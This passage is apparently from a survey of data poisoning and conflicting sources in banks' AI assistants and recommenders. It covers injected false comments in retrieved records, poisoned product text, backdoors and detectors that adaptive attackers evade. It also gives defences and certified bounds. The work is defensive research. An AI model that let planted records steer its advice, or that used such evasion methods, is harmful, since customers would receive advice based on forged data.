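Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant ones to the prompt. These documents may contradict each other even if nobody has tampered with them. Researchers have studied such contradictions mostly outside finance. *CryptoAnalystBench*, a February 2026 study of AI-written reports on cryptocurrency, includes failures to reconcile sources among its error categories and notes that no rigorous work had yet described such errors in systems that use several tools.

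The financial studies suggest that false information often enters a model's reasoning without changing its decision. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of automated traders, describes an attack that generated false financial news and refined it based on the trader's responses. Of the false items, 69% entered the trader's decision process, but only 26.7% changed the trade. A model can also create a conflict by misreading true records. *FinanceComplexQA* (2026) reports that some models retrieved the right financial table but read the wrong row, or retrieved a passage about the right company but missed which period it covered.

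How a model should respond depends on why the sources disagree. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) makes this argument with 458 questions, each labelled with the type of conflict in its search results. The types include outdated information, misinformation and real differences of opinion, and *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) also uses them. Suppose two sources disagree about a customer's salary, as in the earlier example, and the newer one gives the higher figure. The assistant should use the newer figure if the customer has had a pay rise, but if the newer document is a forgery, doing so means accepting the attacker's false salary.

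Assistants are safer when they prefer reliable sources, but repetition can override that preference. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested language models on conflicting documents attributed to invented sources. The models trusted some types of source more than others, but repeating the claim from a less credible source was enough to reverse that preference. A correction presented in the paper reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences. If bank assistants behave the same way, several small false entries could outweigh one verified document.

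Detecting a conflict is also easier than resolving it. The system in *ConflictRAG* (2026) scored 88.7% at detecting conflicts, compared with 58.6% for the alternative, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Its answers improved by only 5 to 6 percentage points, or 3 to 4 after allowing for possible bias toward their format in the AI model that graded them. Another system in the comparison did slightly worse than plain retrieval, probably because it filtered out too much of the contradictory evidence.

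### False descriptions of products

An attacker can also change the product descriptions instead of the customer's records. *Poison-RAG* (Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia, 2025) tested this on a recommender that matches users to films by comparing text, using data on 365 users and 3,079 films. The attacker could alter one, three or five tags per film, such as "zombie" or "survival", and aimed to make the recommender rank popular films lower and obscure ones higher.

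Altering one tag per film, chosen separately for each, slightly reduced the share of cases in which the recommender correctly suggested a popular film, from 32.3% to 30.2%. Using the same pool of tags for the whole catalogue had the opposite effect, raising that share to at least 40%. Neither method reliably promoted obscure films, and the share of correct suggestions for them fell from 9.1% to 4.5% with one individually chosen tag. This is good news for banks if it carries over to funds, since an issuer is more likely to want to promote an obscure fund than to demote a popular one.

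In Nazary and colleagues' tests on popular films, one chosen tag did more damage when the system also used descriptions written by a language model. It cut the share of correct suggestions from 37.5% to 19.8%, a far larger fall than without the descriptions. Nazary and colleagues nevertheless suggest that the descriptions offer a partial defence, because many films had no tags. In the text they attribute the smaller fall to the system with the descriptions, but their tables show that it occurred in the system without them.

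A later study, *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025), also found that carefully designed changes to product text can alter recommendations. It recommends checking where the text came from. A fund's issuer usually writes its description, so a bank could reduce the risk by having its own staff write the text that the recommender reads.

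### Defences for language models

The simplest defence, which Vissers and Van hamme advise, is to give the model only the fields that a question requires. An assistant that reports last month's spending, for instance, needs amounts and categories but usually not the text that strangers attached to their transfers.

When the model needs outside text, developers can separate it from instructions and label where it came from. Neither measure is fully reliable, because the model still processes everything as text. The benchmark by Li and colleagues used both in a basic form, supplying the user's request separately from the page and labelling the comment as external, but the false comments still succeeded about half the time.

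Telling the model to ignore all outside information worked better. It cut the average success rate of the two comments from 62% to 10% for Jev 1.13, though only from 53% to 42% for Luna Decisions. But an assistant can't ignore transaction descriptions if the customer asks about them. Telling the models to weigh outside information cautiously lowered the success rate of false conclusions but raised that of false interpretations in three of the four models.

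The effect of warning labels also depends heavily on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its decision 46% of the time when Wang and Saxena presented false news as an ordinary headline, but never when they placed the same news in a separate block marked as adversarial. For two of the other three models, the label made almost no difference. A bank could use such a label only if it already knew which records were false. Without that knowledge, it can only label records by origin, for example as confirmed by the employer, entered by the customer or sent by a stranger.

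Ordinary software can do the arithmetic instead of the model. If a program adds up a customer's deposits and gives the model only the total, a comment with a false total is much less likely to replace it. A few lines of code would correctly perform every calculation in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. Such programs must still use the right records. *VeriFin* (2026), a system that checks financial claims written by language models, therefore restricts its evidence to the one company filing in question. An automated trader could similarly compare its stored holdings with the broker's records before each trade, though neither check helps when the underlying record is false.

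Showing the conflict to the customer can settle questions that calculation alone cannot. Bakshi and colleagues tested this with 200 households whose latest answer about risk differed from an earlier one. When the models gave advice immediately, the new answer changed the recommended share of stocks by an average of 33.5 percentage points. When the models first asked about the change and the customer said the new answer was a mistake, the effect shrank to 1.9 points. When the customer confirmed the change, the advice still reflected the new answer.

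The replies in that test were scripted and perfectly clear, so asking a question would probably work less well in real conversations. But a general warning did worse than a question. In a separate test, telling the models that customers' answers about risk are unreliable raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for customers who had said they would take no financial risk.

An assistant that asks a customer about conflicting records should say exactly what conflicts. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a benchmark for company assistants, gives credit for recognising a conflict only if the answer describes what the sources disagree about. It gives none if the model ignores the conflict, picks a side without saying so or invents a reason why both sources could be true. *ConflictScore* (2026) includes a prompt instructing the model to attribute claims to their documents and acknowledge disagreements.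 A bank's assistant might tell a customer that their profile gives a salary of €30,000 while an uploaded payslip implies €60,000, and ask which is current. Asking protects honest customers against false records created by other people. A customer who forged the payslip will confirm it, so the bank has to check large discrepancies with the employer or another independent source.

Banks also need to log the records behind each answer and where those records came from. Without such a log, a bank that discovers a false record cannot tell which customers received advice based on it. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found that only one of the trading systems it reviewed logged the path from evidence to trade.

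## How poisoned records are detected, and why some are missed

A bank can check a record at several points before a model learns from it. When the record arrives, the bank can test whether its values are possible and whether other sources agree with them. It can then look at who wrote the record and when. Once there is enough data to train a model, the bank can look for improbable labels, records with unusual influence and customers whose histories are too alike.

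### Rules and checks between sources

Most rules for financial data come from arithmetic or from the order of events. An account's opening balance, plus the money paid in and minus the money paid out, must equal its closing balance. A customer cannot decline an offer before the bank makes it.

Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, drew up rules of this kind for the Lending Club loan data. They found 94 limits on single values and 10 relationships between features. One relationship links the monthly instalment I to the amount L, the monthly interest rate R and the number of months T:

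I = L × R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1).

For a loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months, the monthly instalment is $332. If someone changes only the amount, to $12,000, the record breaks the rule linking these figures, because the instalment should now be $399.

Simonetto and colleagues altered loan applications to change the decisions of a trained neural network. A standard attack that ignored the rules for a valid application changed 22% of decisions, but none of the altered applications was valid. An attack that followed the rules succeeded with valid applications 97% of the time against the neural network and 42% of the time against a random forest. Both attacks were made at prediction time and assumed an attacker who knew the model and the rules. The same rules would catch carelessly falsified training records, but not records from a forger who can calculate an instalment consistent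 with the rest of the application.

Genuine records can also fail checks. Niewzwaag and colleagues found outliers and implausible values in the real Lending Club data, so a failed check is only weak evidence of an attack, though it is a reason to correct the record or ask about it.

Comparing sources can catch false records that are internally consistent. For example, a bank can compare the salary a customer states on an application form with the employer's monthly payments. The comparison helps only if the sources are independent. A matching income figure from a credit agency adds no evidence if the agency copied it from the same form.

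### Who wrote the record, and what else they wrote

Provenance is information about where a record came from, such as the account, employee or supplier that wrote it, the time, the device and the source of any money. With this information, a bank can use one confirmed false record to find others. Suppose a customer denies having refused the bond fund, and the bank traces the refusal to one employee's login. If 47 of the 60 responses entered under that login in the segment were refusals, the refusal rate is 78%, compared with 20% among the segment's real customers. The bank now has 60 records to check instead of 20,000. The employee may still be innocent, since someone who handles complaints will record more refusals than a colleague in sales.

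*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes and England, 2021) proposes using cryptography to protect training data. A common tool is a hash, a short code computed from a record's contents. If someone later changes an acceptance to a refusal, the record no longer matches its hash and the training program can reject it, as long as the intruder could not replace the hash too. The paper extends this protection to the training software, the finished model and the test data. This would stop many insiders from editing stored labels, but it would not stop a fake customer, because a matching hash proves only that nobody has changed the record since the bank stored it.

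The time of entry can also help reveal poisoned records. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes an early defence that assumes an attack appears only in short intervals over a long enough period. If all 47 false refusals arrived in one week, they would stand out. But an attacker who falsifies one response in eight every month leaves no clean interval for comparison.

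### Labels that a model finds improbable

Confident learning looks for wrong labels by checking the probability each label gets from models that were not trained on it. In the version that Chibane and colleagues tested, a program trains several models on different random subsets of the data. Each record's trust score is the average probability that the models not trained on that record gave to its recorded label. If three such models gave a customer's recorded refusal probabilities of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, the trust score is 0.15. The bank can then review or remove the records with the lowest scores.

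The scores are probabilities, so their reliability depends on the model's calibration. An uncalibrated model is often underconfident about rare labels, so it gives low scores to correct records with those labels. In November 2025, Chibane and colleagues reported that calibrating the models first improves detection. They tested confident learning and three related detectors on 19 tabular and text datasets, including one of bank marketing records. Between 3% and 50% of the labels were wrong because of crude automatic labelling rules, which produce more realistic errors than random flips. After removing the least trusted records, they trained a new classifier on the rest and measured its log loss on clean data. Calibration significantly reduced the loss for all four detectors. It also stopped them from removing records with rare labels faster than other records.

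A few dozen calibration records were enough to help, and the benefit levelled off in the hundreds. The records needed correct labels. When they contained the same kinds of error as the training data, gains and losses roughly cancelled out, and calibrated detectors did about as well as uncalibrated ones. The paper nevertheless calls calibration consistently beneficial in that case. The researchers also used clean data to decide how many records to remove, so a bank would need a verified sample for that step too.

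None of these errors came from an attacker. Like Liu and colleagues' reweighting, confident learning can't distinguish the 47 false refusals of the bond fund from the 40 real ones, because the model gives every refusal the same probability.

### Records that change the model too much

A bank can also measure how each record changes the model. Koh and colleagues describe Reject on Negative Impact, which trains one model on a small set of trusted records and another on the same set plus one new record. It rejects the new record if the two models differ too much. Influence functions estimate the record's effect more quickly, without the second training run.

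Influence measures how much damage a record would do if it were false, but not whether it is false, because a real refusal of the bond fund changes the model exactly as much as an invented one. A large influence is still a good reason to check a record early. Influence is more informative when measured for a whole source at once. If deleting every record from one login raises the bond fund's probability from 0.648 to 0.80, the bank should find out where those records came from before it trains on them.

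### Profiles that are too alike

An attacker who uses several accounts to promote one fund has to make all of them buy it, and this overlap can reveal the group. Wang and colleagues describe several detectors built on this idea. One, GAGE, links users who rate products similarly, turns the resulting network into vectors and clusters the vectors. Another divides each product's ratings into fixed time intervals, treats the users who rated it in the same interval as a possible group, and ranks the groups by how suspicious they look.

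*SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a small language model to statistical checks on users' histories. The checks first flag any user whose history is very similar to someone else's, or who chose an unusually large share of unpopular products. The model then processes the titles and descriptions of the products in each flagged history and classifies the user as real or fake. Its training penalizes accepting a fake user more heavily than rejecting a real one.

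The study tested six detectors after adding fake profiles equal to 1% of the number of real users. The table gives averages over six kinds of attack on film and clothing data. CBS rates users as more suspicious when their behaviour links them to other suspicious users. Llama 3 is a much larger general language model that was not trained specifically for this task.

| Detector | Fakes caught, films | Real users flagged, films | Fakes caught, clothing | Real users flagged, clothing |
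|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-VarSelect | 21.4% | 16.8% | 26.4% | 31.7% |
| GAGE | 40.3% | 24.9% | 88.9% | 6.5% |
| DGA-MFCA | 58.9% | 10.1% | 65.0% | 7.7% |
| CBS | 95.0% | 1.6% | 76.9% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 92.7% | 0.7% | 91.6% | 2.3% |
| SemanticShield | 100% | 0.07% | 99.7% | 0.5% |

Detection rates varied widely by attack, which the averages don't show. On the film data, GAGE caught every profile from the bandwagon attack and none from the random attack. SemanticShield was far more consistent, but it had the advantage of training on examples from the same six attacks. It still caught 97–100% of the fake profiles from two attacks not included in its training.

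Similarity between customers' records would be weaker evidence of poisoning in a bank. Customers in FAR-Trans trade rarely and mostly in a few popular assets, which means many honest customers must have identical histories. The check for unpopular products would also flag genuine buyers of a niche fund. A bank would do better to compare details that unrelated honest customers rarely share, such as devices, addresses and funding accounts.

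### The dual-defence design

*A Dual Defense Design Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Dang, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) combines a detector with a change to training. It defends NeuMF, a neural version of matrix factorisation, in experiments on two film datasets and one music-listening dataset.

The first defence adds random noise and a penalty on large parameter values to the training loss, so that a few fake profiles have less power to bias the model towards the product they promote. The second defence is a detector that converts each user's history into a short vector and generates extra synthetic histories that resemble trusted real ones. It then trains two networks against each other, one to produce artificial histories and the other to distinguish them from real ones. The latter scores every user in the data, and the detector classifies users who score below a threshold as fake.

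The table shows how often the target product appeared in users' recommendations when the attacker chose it at random. HINT is an earlier defence that uses influence functions to find the most important training records and adds helpful noise to them.

| Dataset and fake profiles | No defence | HINT | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films, 0.5% of users | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Films, 5% | 1.51% | 0.80% | 0.49% |
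| Music, 0.5% | 0.47% | 0.32% | 0.31% |
| Music, 5% | 2.43% | 1.63% | 1.83% |

The penalty worked well on films and changed the recommender's nDCG by less than 0.002. On the music data, HINT did better against the larger attack. But in tests on simpler classifiers, Koh and colleagues found that strengthening such a penalty often made poisoning more damaging, because a more constrained model can no longer fit both the false records and the true ones. The results may differ because their attacker wanted to cause general errors, while Dang and colleagues' attacker wanted to promote one product.

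The detector's accuracy and recall were both about 90%, compared with an accuracy of about 70% for an earlier method. If it classified about 90% of all users and about 90% of the fake ones correctly, it must have wrongly flagged about one in ten real users. *Privacy-Preserving and Security Schemes in Deep Learning-Based Recommendation Systems* (Dang, 2025) extends the design to image and text data and to recommenders that use language models.

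### Why most flags can be wrong

Poisoned records are rare, so even a test with a low false-alarm rate can flag more clean records than poisoned ones. If 500 of 100,000 records are poisoned, a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 450 poisoned records and 1,990 clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Honest | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
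| Total | 2,440 | 97,560 | 100,000 |

About 18% of the flagged records (450 of 2,440) are actually poisoned. With the dual-defence detector's implied false-alarm rate of 10%, there would be 9,950 false alarms, and only 4% of flagged records would be poisoned.

By the same calculation, if there were one fake user for every 100 real ones, about 93% of the flags from SemanticShield, the strongest detector in the earlier table, would be correct on films and 66% on clothing. With one fake user for every 1,000 real ones and the same error rates, those figures would fall to 59% and 16%. Many published tests, including Fursov and colleagues', use a much larger share of false records than a bank is likely to face.

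Deleting all 2,440 flagged records would still reduce the share of poisoned records from 0.5% to 0.05%. Reviewing them first would keep the genuine ones, but it would take about 400 hours at ten minutes per record. A second test on the flagged records can shorten the review. If it has the same error rates as the first test and its errors are unrelated, it flags 405 of the poisoned records and about 40 of the genuine ones, so 91% of the records it flags are poisoned. Tests that examine the same features tend to misclassify the same records, so a test based on purchase histories combines better with a check of devices or funding accounts than with another test of purchase histories.

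### Unusual customers

False alarms are rarely spread evenly across customers. If a group of unusual customers accounts for 2,000 of the 100,000 records and receives half of the 1,990 false alarms, deleting the flagged records removes about half of the bank's data on them. The model then treats them more like everyone else, and its recommendations for them get worse.

*Like Oil and Water* (Panaitescu-Liess, Kaya and colleagues, 2025) showed that a poisoning filter for image classifiers can also remove honest data. The filter removed training images that the model processed unlike most others, including many honest ones from small groups, such as water birds photographed on land. In one case, the lowest accuracy for any group was 41% with those images removed and 55% with them kept.

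Some training methods do the opposite and give extra weight to examples that a model finds hard. This helps small groups, but it can also strengthen an attack. In the same tests, these methods selected 98–100% of the poisoned images for extra weight, compared with 93–97% of the images from the smallest real group. One attack that had failed completely without the extra weight succeeded over 97% of the time with it. Adding a filter did not solve the problem, because the filter and the weighting relied on similar signs. A bank that wants to protect unusual customers has to check flagged records against outside evidence before it deletes them or gives them extra weight. Until then, it can keep using the records for the customer's own recommendations and leave them out of training.

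### Can some poison never be detected?

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a planted pattern from a natural one. They pasted hats onto photographs of cats, after which adding a hat to a photograph of another animal made the model more likely to answer "cat". Each altered photograph was plausible and had the correct label. In a widely used image dataset, a tennis ball already has a similar effect, though nobody planted it.

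A false record in a bank's data can be identical to one an honest customer would produce. A detector that checks only the contents of records must treat the two the same way, so it flags both or neither. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as the customer's own account of what happened.

This reasoning holds for two identical records, but it applies to poisoning in general only if honest customers produce records like the poisoned ones about as often as attackers do. Suppose a certain odd combination of purchases appears in one of every 10,000 honest records and one of every 10 poisoned records. If 0.5% of all records are poisoned, a record with that combination has about an 83% chance of being poisoned, even though an honest customer could have produced it. Attackers can avoid such combinations, but the records that change a model most are often unusual.

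The argument also assumes that the detector checks records one at a time. The bond fund in the two-fund example had 87 refusals in 247 responses. If customers still accepted 80% of offers, the bank would expect about 49 refusals, give or take 6. Chance almost never produces an excess of 38, so a detector that counted refusals could tell that something had changed, even though each refusal looks ordinary. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows how someone who controls the training itself can build backdoors that no efficient test can find. But it suggests that an attacker who only poisons data would probably leave detectable traces, because existing methods can find the statistical pattern that many poisoned examples share.

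A bank can't tell from an excess of refusals which 47 are false, or whether any are, because a rival bank might have raised its savings rate and made the bond fund less attractive. The excess can also be too small to notice. In a segment with 20 real offers and 16 acceptances, five false refusals lower the acceptance rate to 16/25 = 0.64, enough to put the equity fund first. The bank would then see nine refusals where it expected five. Chance alone produces nine or more about 5% of the time, so a bank that monitors 500 such segments would get more than 20 false alarms per check.

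Outside evidence can resolve both problems, but the right kind depends on the attack. If an employee falsified real customers' answers, the bank can phone the customers. Calling five of the 87 people at random would reach at least one victim about 98% of the time. If the refusals came from fake accounts, whoever answers the phone will confirm the refusals, so the bank has to verify the account holders' identities.

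Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every detector depends on an assumption, and that an attacker who can break that assumption escapes detection. Some detectors work only if poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the model, and an attacker can design examples that don't. Others work only if poisoned examples make the model worse on honest data, which they may not do if their labels are correct. Their own method works only if the planted pattern affects the model more strongly than any other pattern. They train many models on random subsets of the data and flag the examples whose shared pattern changes predictions fastest as more of them are added. If a natural pattern is stronger, which in a bank's data might be a genuine sign of wealth, the method flags the examples that share it instead.

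### Attackers who know the detector

Koh and colleagues tested false records designed to pass the filters. They used five common filters, which removed records that were far from the average for their label, far from their nearest neighbours, outside the main patterns in the data, or badly fitted by the model. Each filter discarded the most suspicious 5% of the data. None of the earlier attacks they tried got past these filters, but their new attacks raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% with false records equal to 3% of the data.

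The attacks worked partly because the false records were placed close together. A filter that measures distance flags odd records that have no near neighbours, but these had each other as neighbours, so they passed as normal. None of the five filters checked for records that were too alike. A bank that checked for both isolated records and near-copies would leave the attacker fewer ways to avoid detection, but it would also get more false alarms.

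The attacker in these experiments knew all the training data, the test data and the training method. When the researchers changed the training method without changing the attack, four of the filters did no better, but the one that removed records the model fitted poorly greatly reduced the damage. Keeping the model's details secret can therefore help, though a bank can't rely on secrecy against an insider.

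Detectors of fake profiles also miss more fakes when the attacker adapts. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026) reports that five detectors caught 57–92% of the fakes from earlier attacks, but only 26–35% when the attacker adapted.

Most of the other evaluations do not test attackers who know how the detector works. Chibane and colleagues studied labelling errors with no attacker. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested SemanticShield on two new attacks, but neither was designed to evade it. Dang and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew their detector, although they criticise an earlier detector because attackers could evade it by changing how they created fake users. Wang and colleagues list a few attacks whose designers did test them against current detectors. A detection rate measured on fixed attacks is best read as an upper estimate of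 the rate once attackers learn how the detector works.

Attackers can adapt most easily when a detector checks only a record's contents, because a program can generate another purchase history in seconds. Evading a check on where records come from costs far more, because the attacker has to pay for new accounts whenever the bank closes the old ones.

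## Mathematical limits on the damage

Every detector misses some false records, so a bank also needs to know how much harm the missed ones can do. Researchers have proved that some amounts of corruption defeat every training method. They have also proved upper limits, called certified bounds, on how much any attack of a stated size can change a model's output. These results don't require guessing the attacker's method, but each rests on assumptions that a bank's data may not meet.

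### What no training method can withstand

Kearns and Li proved the best-known impossibility result, which Diochnos presents in simplified form. Suppose 95% of a bank's customers are employed and 5% are retired, and the bank wants to predict who will accept a bond fund. Every employed customer accepts. The retired customers either all accept or all decline, and the bank doesn't know which. The two possible rules disagree about 5% of customers, so choosing the wrong one gives an error rate of 5%.

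The bank collects 10,000 honest responses, including 500 from retired customers, who all gave the same answer. An attacker adds 500 false records of retired customers giving the opposite answer. The data now contain 500 retired customers who accept and 500 who decline, whether the true rule is that retired customers accept or that they decline. The bank can only guess which rule is true, and more data won't help if the attacker keeps adding false records at the same rate.

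The attacker wrote 500 of the 10,500 records, or 4.76%. In general, let ε be the share of cases on which two rules disagree and η the share of the data that the attacker controls. Honest records make up 1 − η of the data, and a share ε of those concern the disputed cases. The two labels are equally common when

η = (1 − η)ε, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε).

At this level of corruption, no method can guarantee an error rate below ε. An attacker who controls more of the data can achieve the same result by making the extra records honest. The limit is 9.1% of the data for an error target of 10%, and 0.99% for a target of 1%, so a bank that wants a more accurate model can tolerate less corruption.

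The limit is much stricter than the one for random label flips, which don't change the ranking of competing rules as long as the flip rate is below one half. Someone who controlled the labels of a random 4.76% of records could change only about 24 of the 500 retired customers' responses. The attacker in the theorem also chooses the features, so every false record can describe a retired customer. Someone who opens fake accounts can do much the same.

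The theorem assumes that the training method must work for any mix of customers, including the hardest to learn from. Real data may be easier. A bank knows roughly how many retired customers it has, so it could notice that this attack doubles their number in the records. In this example, all retired customers respond the same way, so a single verified response from one of them would also show which records are correct.

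Real responses are usually split, so the attack needs fewer false records but does less harm. If 80% of the 500 retired customers accept, 300 false refusals make the two labels equally common. A model that then predicts refusal is wrong about 80% of retired customers instead of 20%, which adds 3 percentage points to its overall error rate.

### A bound that tightens as a customer's history grows

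*Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Van Roy and Yan, 2009) proves a limit on the damage to recommenders it calls linear. A linear recommender learns the probability of each possible set of customer responses. When it is trained on two groups of customers together, it learns the weighted average of what it would learn from each group alone. If 10% of accounts are fake, its predictions for a new customer are therefore a weighted average of the predictions of two models, with 90% of the weight on a model trained only on the real accounts and 10% on a model trained only on the fake ones.

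As the customer responds to more products, the recommender shifts weight towards whichever model predicted those responses better. If the fake model gives each of the customer's actual responses half the probability that the honest model gives it, the weight on the fake model falls from 10% to 1.4% after three responses and 0.35% after five. New customers are the most exposed because the recommender has no responses from them with which to compare the models.

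Van Roy and Yan measure the change in a prediction by its Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no prediction that manipulation moves from p to q, it is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is 0 if the prediction doesn't change and 0.054 if it falls from 0.80 to 0.65. Distortion is the average divergence over the first n products that a customer responds to, assuming the customer behaves as the honest model predicts. If a share r of the accounts is fake, then

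distortion ≤ (1/n) ln(1/(1 − r)).

The bound holds because adding the fake model can't reduce the probability of any set of responses to less than 1 − r times its probability under the honest model. The ratio of the honest probability to the combined one is therefore at most 1/(1 − r), so the total divergence over all products is at most log(1/(1 − r)). Dividing by n gives the bound.

Distortion also limits the damage to yes-or-no predictions, whose average accuracy can fall by at most the square root of half the distortion. The table shows both limits, with the number of products in the first column.

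| n | Distortion, 10% fake accounts | Fall in accuracy, 10% fake | Fall in accuracy, 0.1% fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.105 | 23 points | 2.2 points |
| 3 | 0.035 | 13 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 0.0105 | 7.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 22 | 0.0048 | 4.9 points | 0.5 points |

More than half of the customers in FAR-Trans made three transactions or fewer, so the top two rows matter most for a bank with similar customers. The last column corresponds to about 29 fake accounts.

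Van Roy and Yan suggest that a site with 80% accuracy could keep its accuracy at 75% when 10% of its accounts are fake, by asking each new customer to rate 21 products first. The theorem doesn't fully support this, because it limits only the average distortion over a customer's products, and most of the distortion could fall on one prediction. Suppose the fake customers behave exactly like real ones except that they all buy a niche fund. If a real customer has a 5% chance of buying it, the recommender predicts 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 100% = 14.5%. A long history of other purchases doesn't correct this, because real and fake customers make those purchases in the same way.

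Van Roy and Yan acknowledge that their results give no guarantee for individual products. They argue that a recommender can still be useful if one prediction is badly wrong and the rest are sound. That is reasonable for a film site, but the argument is weaker for financial products because an issuer promoting a single fund only needs to distort the prediction for that fund.

Recommenders that copy a customer's most similar predecessors, called nearest neighbours, lack even the average guarantee. Van Roy and Yan construct a case in which half the accounts are fake. Each fake profile copies an honest one and fills in the missing ratings with false ones, so it is as similar to a new customer as the original. The fakes cause an average error of about 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, however many products the customer rates.

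Another test compared three methods on Netflix ratings of 500 films by 4,000 users, with fake accounts added to promote half the films. When 10%, 30% and 50% of accounts were fake, a linear method and an approximately linear one stayed within the bound, while a nearest-neighbour method exceeded it. The two robust methods were also more accurate for users with long histories, so robustness didn't require poor predictions. The bound may not apply to banks' models that use matrix factorisation or LightGCN, because these don't generally combine data in the way the proof requires.

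### Influence that accounts have to earn

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) describes an influence limiter that directly limits each account's effect. It gives every account a small initial allowance of influence and lets the account earn more by improving predictions. When an account's response to a product changes the prediction for another customer, the system stores the old and new predictions. Once that customer responds to the product, the system calculates whether the change reduced or increased the error.

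The designer chooses n, the number of fake accounts to withstand, and c, the total damage to tolerate. The limiter then scales down each change an account makes so that the change can't do more harm than the good the account has already done plus c/n. No account can therefore do more than c/n of net harm, and n accounts together can't do more than c.

Suppose c is 1, n is 100, and the system measures error as the square of the difference between the prediction and the outcome. A new account then has an allowance of 0.01. If the current prediction is 0.50, the limiter lets the account raise it only to about 0.51, because a refusal would then add about 0.01 to the squared error. If the customer accepts, the allowance grows by almost 0.01, nearly doubling. After four such successes it is about 0.14, enough to move a prediction from 0.50 to 0.60.

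The limiter also ignores much of what new honest accounts contribute. Setting n to 10,000 instead of 100 would give each account a starting allowance of 0.0001, so each account would need about seven more successes to reach the same influence. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest account grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). They also prove that any recommender with the same protection must lose information at that rate in the worst case.

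An account can look skilled by luck. If 1,000 accounts guess at random on ten yes-or-no outcomes, about one of them will get all ten right. A recommender that withstands more fake accounts therefore needs a longer record before it relies on any account. With no limit on the number of accounts, it could never safely use any account's information. Recommenders that copy successful investors have the same problem.

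The bound on net damage still allows targeted poisoning. An issuer's accounts could gain influence by responding accurately to ordinary funds, then use it to promote the issuer's own. The bound also applies separately to each customer, or group of customers with identical recommendations, so small amounts of damage could add up across a bank's customers. It covers only the immediate change in a prediction. Resnick and Sami warn that an attacker could also use one response to distort later predictions, which the limiter doesn't prevent.

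*DSybil* (Yu, Shi and colleagues) obtains a different bound by assuming that a few very active honest users vote for most of the good items. The system increases its trust in accounts whose votes led a user to good items, but only until the accounts it already trusts provide enough help. The bound on the number of bad recommendations is proportional to D log M, where M is the largest number of fake votes for any one item and D is the smallest number of honest users whose votes cover a large share of the good items, such as 60%.

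In an evaluation using a year of data from the news site Digg, about 12% of recommendations were bad even with 10 billion fake votes per story and an average of only 1,239 honest ones. That fell to about 4% for users who had been using the system for a month when the attack began. But a reader may judge 20 stories a day and know at once whether each was good, while an investor buys a few funds a year and may wait much longer to find out. Slow feedback is also a problem for the influence limiter if a bank wants to reward good investment advice. If the bank only wants to predict what investors will choose, it could use purchases as faster feedback.

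*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* addresses the related problem of deciding whom to deal with in a community. Its protocol limits the damage each malicious member can do, and the loss per user doesn't depend on the size of the community. A bank would still need to limit the number of malicious members, since the damage from each adds up.

### Recommenders that vote

*PORE* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) limits the effect of fake accounts without judging anyone's past accuracy. It trains many recommenders, each on a random sample of users, and combines their recommendations by vote. A fake account can affect only the recommenders whose samples include it.

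Suppose 1,000 recommenders each vote for one fund for a customer. The share fund gets 600 votes and the bond fund comes second with 150. If 200 of the recommenders have fake accounts in their samples, the worst case is that all 200 switch from the share fund to the bond fund. The share fund still wins by 400 votes to 350. A tie would take 225 switched votes, so an attack that reaches fewer recommenders can't change the result, whatever the fake customers buy. PORE uses a more exact calculation based on the random sampling, but the reasoning is similar.

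A recommendation is harder to remove from a longer list. The highest-ranked fund drops out of a list of ten only if ten other funds overtake it. If each recommender has one vote, the attacker must divide the corrupted votes among those ten. Jia and colleagues use this to calculate the minimum number of original recommendations that will remain after a given number of fake accounts are added. An older voting guarantee, adapted from classifiers, considers each product separately. On a dataset of 10 million film ratings, it could not guarantee that any recommendation would remain after even one fake user was added.

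Sample size determines how strong the protection is. One of the film datasets has 6,040 users, and the main tests used samples of 500. By the sampling formula, one fake user appears in about 8% of such samples, and with ten fake users, 42% of samples contain none. With samples of 100, 85% would contain none of the ten, but each recommender would train on much less data.

When there was no attack, the vote lowered accuracy slightly with one type of recommender and raised it with another. On the same dataset with samples of 1,000, 26.3% of the ten films recommended by the vote were ones that users had rated in the test data, compared with 27.0% for a single recommender of the first type. With the second type, the figures were 36.3% for the vote and 32.4% for the single recommender.

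This method takes more computation. Jia and colleagues trained 100,000 recommenders in their main tests, partly because each one makes recommendations only to users in its own sample. With samples of 500 from 6,040 users, about 8,300 of the 100,000 recommenders can vote on any one user's recommendations. At a bank with 29,090 customers, the figure would be about 1,700. The vote shares are also statistical estimates, and the main tests allowed a 0.1% chance that the guarantee would be wrong for at least one user.

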